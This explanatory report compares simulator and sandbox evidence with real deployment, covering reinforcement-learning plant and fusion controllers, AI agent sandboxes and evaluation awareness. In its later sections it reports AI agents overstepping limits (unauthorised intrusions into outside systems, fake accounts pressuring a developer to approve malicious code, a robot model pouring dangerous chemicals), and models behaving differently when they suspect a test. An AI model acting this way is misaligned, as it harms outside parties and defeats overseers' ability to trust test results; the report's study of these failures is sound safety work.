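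Yokogawa (2022) says the program learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked its proposed actions against live data and past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the operators next spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

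The program began controlling the valves directly only after that, and did so for 35 days in January and February 2022. During that time, the plant produced no substandard product and no operator had to take over. Rule-based limits restricted the program's actions, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

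Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year the program worked across a 40°C range of outdoor temperatures and used 40% less steam than manual control. Engineers kept the same control model after modifying the plant during a maintenance shutdown. By 2026 the program had been in use for more than four years, with no problems attributed to the model. These figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa, which sells the technology, sponsored Control Global's coverage.

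The simulator produced a controller worth trying, but the evidence that it works on the column came from running it there in stages. The six months of advice were especially useful because they supplied data the old records lacked, on how the column responded to the new program's decisions, while a person checked each one. The 35 days of direct control were a much weaker test of reliability. By the zero-failure formula used earlier, 840 hours without a takeover show with 95% confidence only that takeovers happen less than about once every 280 hours. Four years of continuous operation without a takeover would lower that limit to about once every 16 months.

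### Controllers for a fusion device

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in a physics-based simulator and then used them directly on a real device, the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) at a Swiss fusion laboratory. The TCV is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a very hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. The networks set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

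They tried to account for the kind of error in the tank example. From recorded data, they estimated the delays and noise in the sensors and the delay in the power supplies, and built these into the simulator. They varied uncertain properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, without giving the controller their values, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. They also ended simulated runs that entered conditions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate.

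In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. Nobody adjusted the network after its training. In the main demonstration, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, compared with a target of 2 cm. Another network held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second.

Degrave and colleagues doubted that TCV's past data were varied enough to train such controllers, especially for plasma shapes nobody had produced before. A physics-based simulator can predict how the plasma responds to a controller that isn't in the past data. This is the best answer to Bitmead's problem, but it works only if the physics and the measured delays are right.

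A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), ran several controllers in simulation and on TCV. The table gives the typical distance between the plasma's edge and its target in a simple task.

| Controller | Simulation | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
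| Updated training and a refined score | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The simulator correctly predicted that the updated training would help. It also predicted that refining the score would halve the error again, but on the device the error grew. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the refined controller performed worse there. Each controller was run only once, so chance could also explain the reversal. In a harder task, a refined controller positioned the plasma more accurately than its predecessor, but lost control 0.58 seconds into a planned run. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) likewise reports that control on an American fusion device was less precise outside the training conditions.

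Simulation evidence justified these trials because TCV is a research device and a failed run usually ruins little more than the experiment. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma. For devices that cannot tolerate disruptions, they advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

### What an independent shutdown changes

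Chemical plants have long used this kind of protection. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, covers shutdown systems whose sensors, logic and valves bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. A system that closed the tank's inlet at 20 cm above the target would act about 16 minutes after the disturbance, when the unstable swings reached that height. The company would lose some production, but the tank would not overflow.

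With such a system in place, the twin no longer has to show that the controller will never cause an accident. It has to support a claim about how often the controller will need the shutdown:

accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the shutdown fails.

If the controller creates a dangerous situation once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in 1,000, the company can expect one accident in 10,000 years. No twin could support that figure on its own. IEC 61511 also doesn't allow a company to assume that a control system not built to the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The company therefore can't use a lower rate in this calculation, even if a twin suggests one.

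The twin must still provide evidence of how often the controller will create dangerous situations. If they occur once a year instead of once every ten years, accidents become ten times as frequent. If they occur more than once a year, the standard no longer allows this simple calculation.

The multiplication is also valid only if the controller and the shutdown fail independently. If both read the same level sensor and it sticks, the controller overfills the tank and the shutdown doesn't trigger. A controller with access to the shutdown's settings could disable the shutdown, by mistake or because an attacker has taken control. Singh and colleagues warn that a twin's data connections may give attackers more ways in, so neither the twin nor the controller should have access to the shutdown.

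Engineers also set the shutdown's limits to guard against particular hazards, usually mistakes by operators and conventional controllers. A new controller may find a combination of valve settings that no limit covers, or wear out equipment through constant small adjustments. Engineers therefore need to redo the hazard analysis for the new controller, and the twin can help by showing which unusual states the controller reaches. A shutdown that prevents explosions also doesn't show that the controller makes good product or saves energy.

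The argument is weakest when shutting down is itself dangerous. To shut down a fusion device, operators have to reduce the plasma's current gradually, which tends to push the plasma towards several kinds of instability. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent campaign at JET, a larger device in Britain, in which most disruptions happened during this phase. Raising the current by about 15% increased the share of disrupted runs from about 20% to 50%.

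Wang and colleagues used a model that combines physics with neural networks to plan safer shutdowns for the TCV tokamak. They fitted it on 311 earlier runs and checked it on 131 others. Reinforcement learning planned each shutdown in advance, and TCV's usual control system carried it out. In one early test, the gap between the plasma and the wall differed slightly from the plan, one measure of instability rose about tenfold, and the plasma disrupted. The planning had assumed that the control system would follow the plan exactly. The team added deviations like this one to the training, and a later run with a similar deviation stayed stable.

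The team also refitted the model between experiment days. On the last day, they recorded their predictions and then raised the current by 20%, to a level for which they had no high-performance shutdown data. Both runs ended safely. One largely matched the predictions, but the other differed because a heating beam failed and an instability appeared that the model did not include. All four runs that day met the target for current, but so small a sample is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%. On a machine where a disruption is unacceptable, the operators would need many more such steps, each small enough that a wrong prediction would not cause one.

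## How do sandboxes differ from the places where AI agents are deployed?

Developers can usually test the same AI agent they intend to release, so they only have to simulate its surroundings. For office work, those surroundings include other people and whatever they have left on the company's computers.

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer suppliers who ask about unpaid invoices. It tests the agent in a sandbox with a mock mailbox of 200 messages and three tools, for reading mail, looking up invoices and sending replies. The agent handles 195 messages correctly and never sends money or confidential data. The company then gives it a live mailbox and a browser on a computer where the finance manager has saved her passwords. The agent runs for six weeks alongside two others, one for purchasing and one for scheduling.

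### What an agent can reach

In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, proposed a vocabulary for such changes. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. By an AI system's available affordances they mean the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its surroundings offer it. They then distinguish three kinds of capability:

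- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances that it can obtain from where it is.

Their example of the last kind is a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers on its own but can browse the web. It can do the addition by finding an online calculator.

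The invoice agent has no payment tool in either setting. In the sandbox it has no way to pay anyone, but in the company it could open the bank's website, log in with the saved password and make a payment. The model is the same, and nobody decided to let it handle money. A reviewer who only checked whether the company had added a payment tool would miss this new capability.

The table shows what the sandbox results still support after each change.

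| What differs | In the sandbox | In the company | Still supported | No longer supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Three tools | A browser and saved passwords as well | It can look up an invoice and reply | It cannot pay anyone |
| Changing state | 200 fixed messages | New mail arrives and colleagues edit records | It reads a record correctly | It acts on the latest version |
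| Users | A language model plays the suppliers | Real suppliers, some vague or dishonest | It can resolve clear requests | It resolves 97.5% of requests |
| Other agents | None | A purchasing agent and a scheduling agent | It can do its own part of the work | Its errors stay in its own work |
| Duration | One message, then a reset | Six weeks, with notes it keeps for itself | It can do a task from a clean start | It stays reliable |
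| Consequences | Messages go nowhere | Money and data can leave the company | It can make the mistakes seen in the test | Someone can undo its mistakes |

The claims from sandbox tests that still hold in deployment mostly describe what the agent can do, while those that fail describe what it will do or cannot do. Sharkey and colleagues explain why the second kind is harder to establish. Testers can prove that a system is capable of something by getting the system to do it once, in any setting. To show what it tends to do, they need a representative sample of settings. Behavioural tests alone can't prove that a system lacks a capability.

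### Is it the same agent?

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, stores its memory and turns its output into actions. If a company tests a model with one set of software and deploys it with another, the company has changed the agent as well as its surroundings.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, list ways the software around a model can change a test result. One version of the software that extracts commands from the model's text may accept a command that another rejects. A provider's content filter may block a request before it reaches the model, and a test that records only final answers will count this as the model's failure. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process at once, the software must drop or summarise part of it, and the agent may fail because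 it has lost a fact it needed. The invoice agent's sandbox tasks are too short to trigger this last problem.

The scoring can also be misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one test. This can happen when a test checks only the final state of a database and the right response to some requests is to change nothing. The invoice agent would likewise get credit for never paying a fraudulent invoice if it could not pay any invoice.

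### When is a task finished?

Messages in a mock mailbox stay as they are until the agent acts, whereas in a live mailbox a colleague may correct an invoice while the agent is writing about it. Tests of web-browsing agents have used both live and fixed sources. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so their results depend partly on what the search service returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents, which makes comparisons between models fairer but can't show how an agent copes when a page has changed.

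An agent's own actions also take time to have an effect. The smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, cited earlier for its false clearances, shows how much a result can depend on when someone checks it. They ran the same commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. Before each session they tested whether the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they discarded sessions in which daylight made this impossible. They then checked each light after a set delay, starting at a twentieth of a second.

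The simulator cleared all 240 trials whichever question the team asked. The real home gave a different answer to each question.

| Question about each trial | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|
| Does the software show the new state as soon as the command returns? | 240 of 240 |
| Does it show the new state after the set delay? | 20 of 240 |
| Does the camera see the new state after the set delay? | 42 of 240 |
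| Is the light in the right state once it has settled? | 0 of 240 |

All 42 failures that the camera recorded happened when a light was switching off, with delays of a quarter of a second or less. Delays that short would hardly matter to a person in the room, but an agent that checks after a tenth of a second may act as if the light were already off while it is still on. The invoice agent could meet a slower version of the same problem. A bank might accept a transfer within a second and reject it the next morning because the account number is wrong. If the sandbox's mock bank settles every transfer instantly, an agent that never checks again will pass.

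Other people can also change the environment where an agent is deployed. When someone switched on a television without using the home's software, the software kept showing the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. Sensors can also miscount. A door sensor recorded 85 changes when a door opened and closed only 20 times.

The commands in those 240 trials followed a fixed plan. In another 32 trials, an AI agent chose its own actions, and the pattern was the same. The camera recorded 12 failures shortly after the agent's last action and none once the lights had settled.

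How often false clearances occur depends on the installation. In an office and a second home, the team found none in 200 trials, because the software there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. However, the team couldn't certify the cameras at those sites for timing below a second, so it could have missed brief failures like those seen in the first home. A developer can't assume that a false clearance rate measured in one customer's building will hold in another's.

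Zhan and colleagues also tried adding a second simulator. They replayed 160 of the trials in it, and its results matched the first simulator's on every trial that both could evaluate. Both cleared trials in which the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance rate from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because the second simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second and couldn't evaluate the 40 trials with the shortest delay. The simulators' agreement added almost no evidence, as with the two driving simulators that both omit wet leaves.

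Measurements of the actual devices helped more. The successful predictions described earlier were based on them, although a plain table of each device's past behavior did better still in seven of eight sessions under controlled lighting. All of this evidence on prediction comes from 132 trials in one home.

### Who plays the customer?

Many sandboxes use a language model to play the person the agent serves. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. In the retail tasks, a customer might want to change an order or return a delivery. The agent passes if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer received all the information they asked for.

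The researchers first kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a company had set a pass mark of 70%, whether its agent passed would have depended on which model played the customer. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so part of the difference could be chance.

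The team then replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose the tasks by running each one five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant read what the customer wanted and completed four tasks by chatting with the same agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. Its simulated success rate on the same tasks was 50%, because the team had chosen them evenly from the six levels of simulated success. These averages are close, but a company that compared only them would miss large errors in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never solved with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The typical error at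 a given level was about 15 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the team chose them. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. That can't explain the gap on the moderate tasks, which the agent had solved 60% of the time. Since it solved about 68% of all retail tasks with the same simulated customer, it should do slightly better on the moderate tasks when it repeats them, not worse. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could shift the result a lot.

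The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated customers were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and, among younger participants, equally inaccurate for Indians. Testing only with simulated customers would not have shown a company that its agent served some people much worse than others.

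Engineers could also end up fixing the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the conversations with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task, left something out or did only part of it. The simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely, asked more questions and were about twice as likely to include a "please", a "thank you" or an apology in a message. An agent needs to be good at noticing what real customers leave out, and it gets little practice at this with polite, precise simulated customers.

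The study covers one fairly old agent, one kind of shop and one language. Its participants were also role-playing and had no real orders. Real customers know their own orders and may be angrier or more persistent, so the difference between simulated and real customers could be larger than the study measured.

More graders won't correct the error. Caban points out that if they all score conversations with the same unrealistic customers, their agreement shows only that they can score those conversations consistently. He proposes estimating overall validity by multiplying the shares that remain after errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these shares are 70%, 80% and 75%, 42% is left. He presents this as a heuristic, and it should stay one, because nobody has a way to measure validity as a percentage and the τ-bench results show that errors can partly cancel in an average.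 His warning that several moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one is still fair.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The most instructive comparison of an agent's work in simulation and in reality involves vending machines. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, created Vending-Bench to test whether agents remain coherent while running a simulated vending business over long periods. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk by one of the company's founders, Petersson (2026) says the second version involves 2,000 turns, while the other tests he lists involve 175 or fewer.

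In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, an Anthropic model called Claude Sonnet 3.7 working under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It found suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. It offered metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

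After some weeks, on 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later returned to normal, and nobody worked out exactly what had triggered the episode.

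Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was required to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the business lost money became rare.

Anthropic also added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Sometimes the two agents exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

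In July 2025, Reid and colleagues had listed both problems among the ways groups of agents fail. Agents may get stuck in conversational loops, and they may reinforce each other's errors when one is supposed to check the other. The company in the invoice example could easily expose itself to the second problem by having the purchasing agent approve the invoice agent's payments.

Some customers found weaknesses that few programmers would have thought to simulate. One employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius then announced that Mihir had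 been elected chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

These shops were not a paired test of Vending-Bench, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions along the way, and each shop ran only once, whereas researchers can restart the simulation from the same point. The shops were also partly artificial. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. In the second phase, Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. The customers were mostly employees of an AI company, and many of them enjoyed trying to mislead it.

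The shops therefore can't show how accurate Vending-Bench's profit figures are, but they exposed hazards that the simulation was missing. Engineers would expect such gaps in a simulation of any setting that contains people. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

Andon Labs has since used what it learned to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version, in which the agent runs its business for a simulated year and has to deal with problems such as hostile suppliers. Each model's score is an average over five runs. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies by that month. It has since put agents in charge of cafes, stores and radio stations, and Petersson describes turning the records of such businesses into tests that others can repeat.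 Hazards found in real shops can then be used to test later agents, although new shops will probably produce hazards that the tests don't cover.

An agent that runs for longer is also more likely to make a rare mistake at least once. Suppose the invoice agent makes a harmful error on one message in 1,000. The chance of at least one such error is 18% over the 200 sandbox messages, but 78% over 30 working days at 50 messages a day. These figures assume that errors are independent. But the agent keeps notes, so if it records a supplier's bank details wrongly, it may repeat the error every time it reads them.

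### When the sandbox makes an agent look worse

Sandboxes can also exaggerate risk. If Claudius had received the onion request in a sandbox with no colleagues, it might have agreed to an illegal contract, and the testers would have recorded a serious failure. In the office, another person noticed the problem and the contract didn't go ahead. The sandbox result would correctly show that the agent doesn't reliably recognise illegal contracts, but it would wrongly suggest that the company would have broken the law.

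A company can use its safeguards as a reason to discount a failure seen in a sandbox only if it knows how reliable they are. The employee who stopped the onion contract happened to be reading the conversation and to know about an obscure law. A bank has a much better reason if it blocks every transfer to a new account until a second person approves it. Testers who leave such controls out of the sandbox will overstate the risk of the deployment, though they may learn more about the agent.

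The artificial parts of a test can cause failures. Anthropic notes that before the blue blazer episode, Claudius had discovered real inconsistencies in its surroundings, such as being told it was using email when its messages were going through Slack. Anthropic doesn't know whether this contributed, but an agent that had been told the truth about its setup would not have had that reason for confusion. Agents may also behave better or worse when they recognise a test.

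Testers often make a sandbox deliberately tempting, for instance by leaving a password in a file that the agent is bound to open. If the agent uses the password in 30% of runs, they have shown that it sometimes misuses passwords, but not that it will do so on 30% of working days, because most days will not offer the same temptation. To estimate that rate, they would have to weight each situation by how often it occurs in deployment, and hardly anyone knows how often office agents come across other people's passwords.

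### Why not test everything live?

Sandboxes offer control, repeatability and safety. Engineers can give two versions of the invoice agent the same 200 messages, change one thing at a time, and rerun a failure until they understand it. In a live mailbox, each message arrives only once. Engineers can also send the sandboxed agent a thousand fraudulent invoices without risking money.

Zhu and colleagues compare controlled tests to wind tunnels. Engineers who want to know which of two wings is better test both in the same airflow. The measurements are useful because only the wing changes, but they don't guarantee how either wing will perform in other conditions. The paper also distinguishes testing an engine on a bench from timing a Formula 1 car on a track. Lap time depends on the driver, tyres and strategy as well as the engine, so a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better.

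On this view, a live trial differs from a sandbox in what it tests, not only in how realistic it is. The sandbox can show whether a new model handles the same invoices better than the old one, while a live trial can show whether the whole arrangement of agent, staff and suppliers works in this office this month. If the trial goes badly, the company may not be able to tell which part was at fault, and will probably have to reproduce the problem in the sandbox to find out.

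This is correct, but a company that wants to deploy an agent still needs an answer to the second question, however well the first is answered. Under the weakest-evidence rule of Singh and colleagues, even a sandbox with excellent records and repeatability gives no support for safe use of real accounts if nobody has tested the permission controls on those accounts. Running more sandbox tasks would not change that.

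The argument from safety also depends on the sandbox being closed, which testers have to check. In July 2026, agents under evaluation affected real outside systems. Singh and colleagues write that if the boundary fails, the agent may harm people outside, or something may corrupt the test's records and lead reviewers to approve a system on false evidence. They want developers to keep proof that each control was working during the test run. Testers can check whether internet access is blocked by trying to connect from inside the sandbox, since a network diagram only shows what engineers meant to block.

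Most proposals combine the two kinds of test by expanding an agent's affordances in stages. Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before each expansion, including when a developer gives an existing system new tools or more users, and Reid and colleagues recommend increasing exposure gradually. The company could start by letting the invoice agent read the live mailbox and write drafts that a person checks and sends. This would expose it to real suppliers and changing records while its mistakes were still easy to catch. The corrections would also show how often the sandbox results had been wrong. Later the agent could send replies itself, first to a few familiar suppliers. But each stage tests the agent only with the affordances it has then, so a month of good drafts is little evidence of what it would do with a bank password.

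A company can often change the deployment to match the test, whereas a car maker can't remove wet leaves from the streets. If the invoice agent runs under its own account, with no saved passwords and no access to the bank, engineers can check that it can't pay anyone by trying to make a payment from that account, rather than relying on how it behaved in the sandbox. They would still need evidence about what it writes to suppliers, since it has to send real messages to do its job.

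## What happens to the evidence when an agent can tell that it is being tested?

Suppose the company copies its whole office into the invoice agent's sandbox, including the mailbox, the browser, the saved passwords and the colleagues who edit records, and the agent handles every message correctly. If the agent can still tell that it is in a sandbox, it may behave differently in the office, and the test results would not show this. Making the sandbox more accurate does not support the premise that the agent acts in the test as it would in use, unless doing so also removes the cues that let the agent recognize the test.

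Ordinary software made Volkswagen's diesel cars behave differently during tests than on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming the cars to detect official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, which amounted to a paired test. More accurate laboratory instruments would not have revealed the difference.

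Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. If developers reward good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training simply taught models to game the tests of their behaviour. More tests of the same kind would not expose this habit.

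"Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model can identify tests when asked, that it says unprompted that it may be in a test, or that it behaves differently because it suspects one. Researchers have to measure these separately because a model may be able to identify tests but never use that ability, suspect a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behavior.

### Picking out tests and mentioning them

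In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A year later, a model could distinguish one developer's tests from real use almost perfectly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations and in six groups of conventional tests. These included coding tasks, mathematics questions and two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or cheats to get a high score. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's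 written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model says unprompted that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The model reasons about its oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% (alignment tests) |

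The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

These figures don't show that GPT-5.2 knew it was in a test nearly every time. The detector was told to look for tests and saw the whole record, while a working agent has another task and sees only what has happened so far. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted statements as a lower limit on awareness, and the ability to pick out tests when asked as probably close to an upper limit. For GPT-5.2 those limits are very far apart. In the capability tests, which measure skill, the detector identified almost every record, but the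 monitor found no statement that the model suspected an alignment test.

The upper limit matters because a model that can recognize tests could misbehave only when it thinks it isn't being tested. For example, it might misbehave in 1% of the conversations it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it told them apart as well as OpenAI's detector does, it would misbehave in at most 0.011% of tests and about 0.95% of real conversations. A developer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but a million real conversations would contain about 9,500. Nobody has shown that a current model behaves this consistently, but seeing no failures in such tests could not rule it out.

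### Does suspicion change what a model does?

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test is to change that suspicion and nothing else. Bronson Schoen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They reported causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when they think they are being evaluated than when they don't. This is stronger evidence than comparing runs in which a model happened to mention a test with runs in which it did not.

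*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a recent study of robot control, shows how misleading the simpler comparison can be. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous to follow. In one, an operator asks the robot to make up a buffer solution, but the records show that the two bottles hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, the operator presses it up to three times with scripted replies.

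Each task came in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The information about the hazard was available in all six. Models acted unsafely in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with publicly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so most failures did not come from overlooking it. A developer who tested DeepSeek's model only in chat would have cleared it for a job in which it usually acted unsafely, at least in simulation.

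In early versions of the tasks, models often suspected a test when they faced a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before each hazard. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model still seemed to suspect a test in 19% of those where it gave a single answer (apart from replies to the operator) and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's model accounted for most of these cases. The two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, so their near-zero rates are little evidence that they didn't suspect a test.

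All three open-weight models behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This correlation may reflect the setting rather than an effect of suspicion, because suspicion was more common in chat, where the models were safer anyway. Alt's counts for each setting allow a rough check. The last column below shows the difference that would appear if suspicion had no effect within any setting.

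| Model | Unsafe when suspicious | Unsafe otherwise | Difference | Expected from the settings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 15.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 13.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 5.4 points | 7.2 points |

The settings account for nearly two thirds of the difference for the first two models and all of it for the third. The rest could have other causes. An especially blatant hazard may both look like a test and be easier to refuse, and a model's reasoning may turn to the purpose of the request after it has already settled on refusal.

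Alt concludes that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode with the bleach and the acid, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Even if suspicion caused the model's whole 15-point difference, removing it would raise the overall unsafe rate only from 33% to 39%, far less than the rise from 2% to 80% between chat and robot.

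If testers discarded the episodes in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, they would remove far more chat episodes than robot episodes, and that alone would change the rate. They would also keep every episode in which the model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test but hasn't said so, as Anthropic does with interpretability tools. An investigator examines the record of each automated audit, and a judge then scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this score in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.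 Readers can't adjust the audit results without knowing whether awareness made the model's choices safer or more reckless.

### When a model takes reality for a test

Suspicion could also make an agent more reckless, because it has less reason to avoid damage if it believes nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. However much that false statement contributed, testers can't assume that an agent will be more cautious in a declared simulation than in deployment.

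In a similar test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. The two explanations predict the same clean test record but very different behaviour after release, so repeating the test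 would not settle the disagreement.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Many alignment tests now run automatically. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model acts as the auditor. It invents a situation, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tool the tested model uses. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making these audits more realistic.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the model inside a real coding tool that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in deployment.

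The researchers measured the result by showing a copy of the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. A copy that could not tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Coding audit with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
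| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
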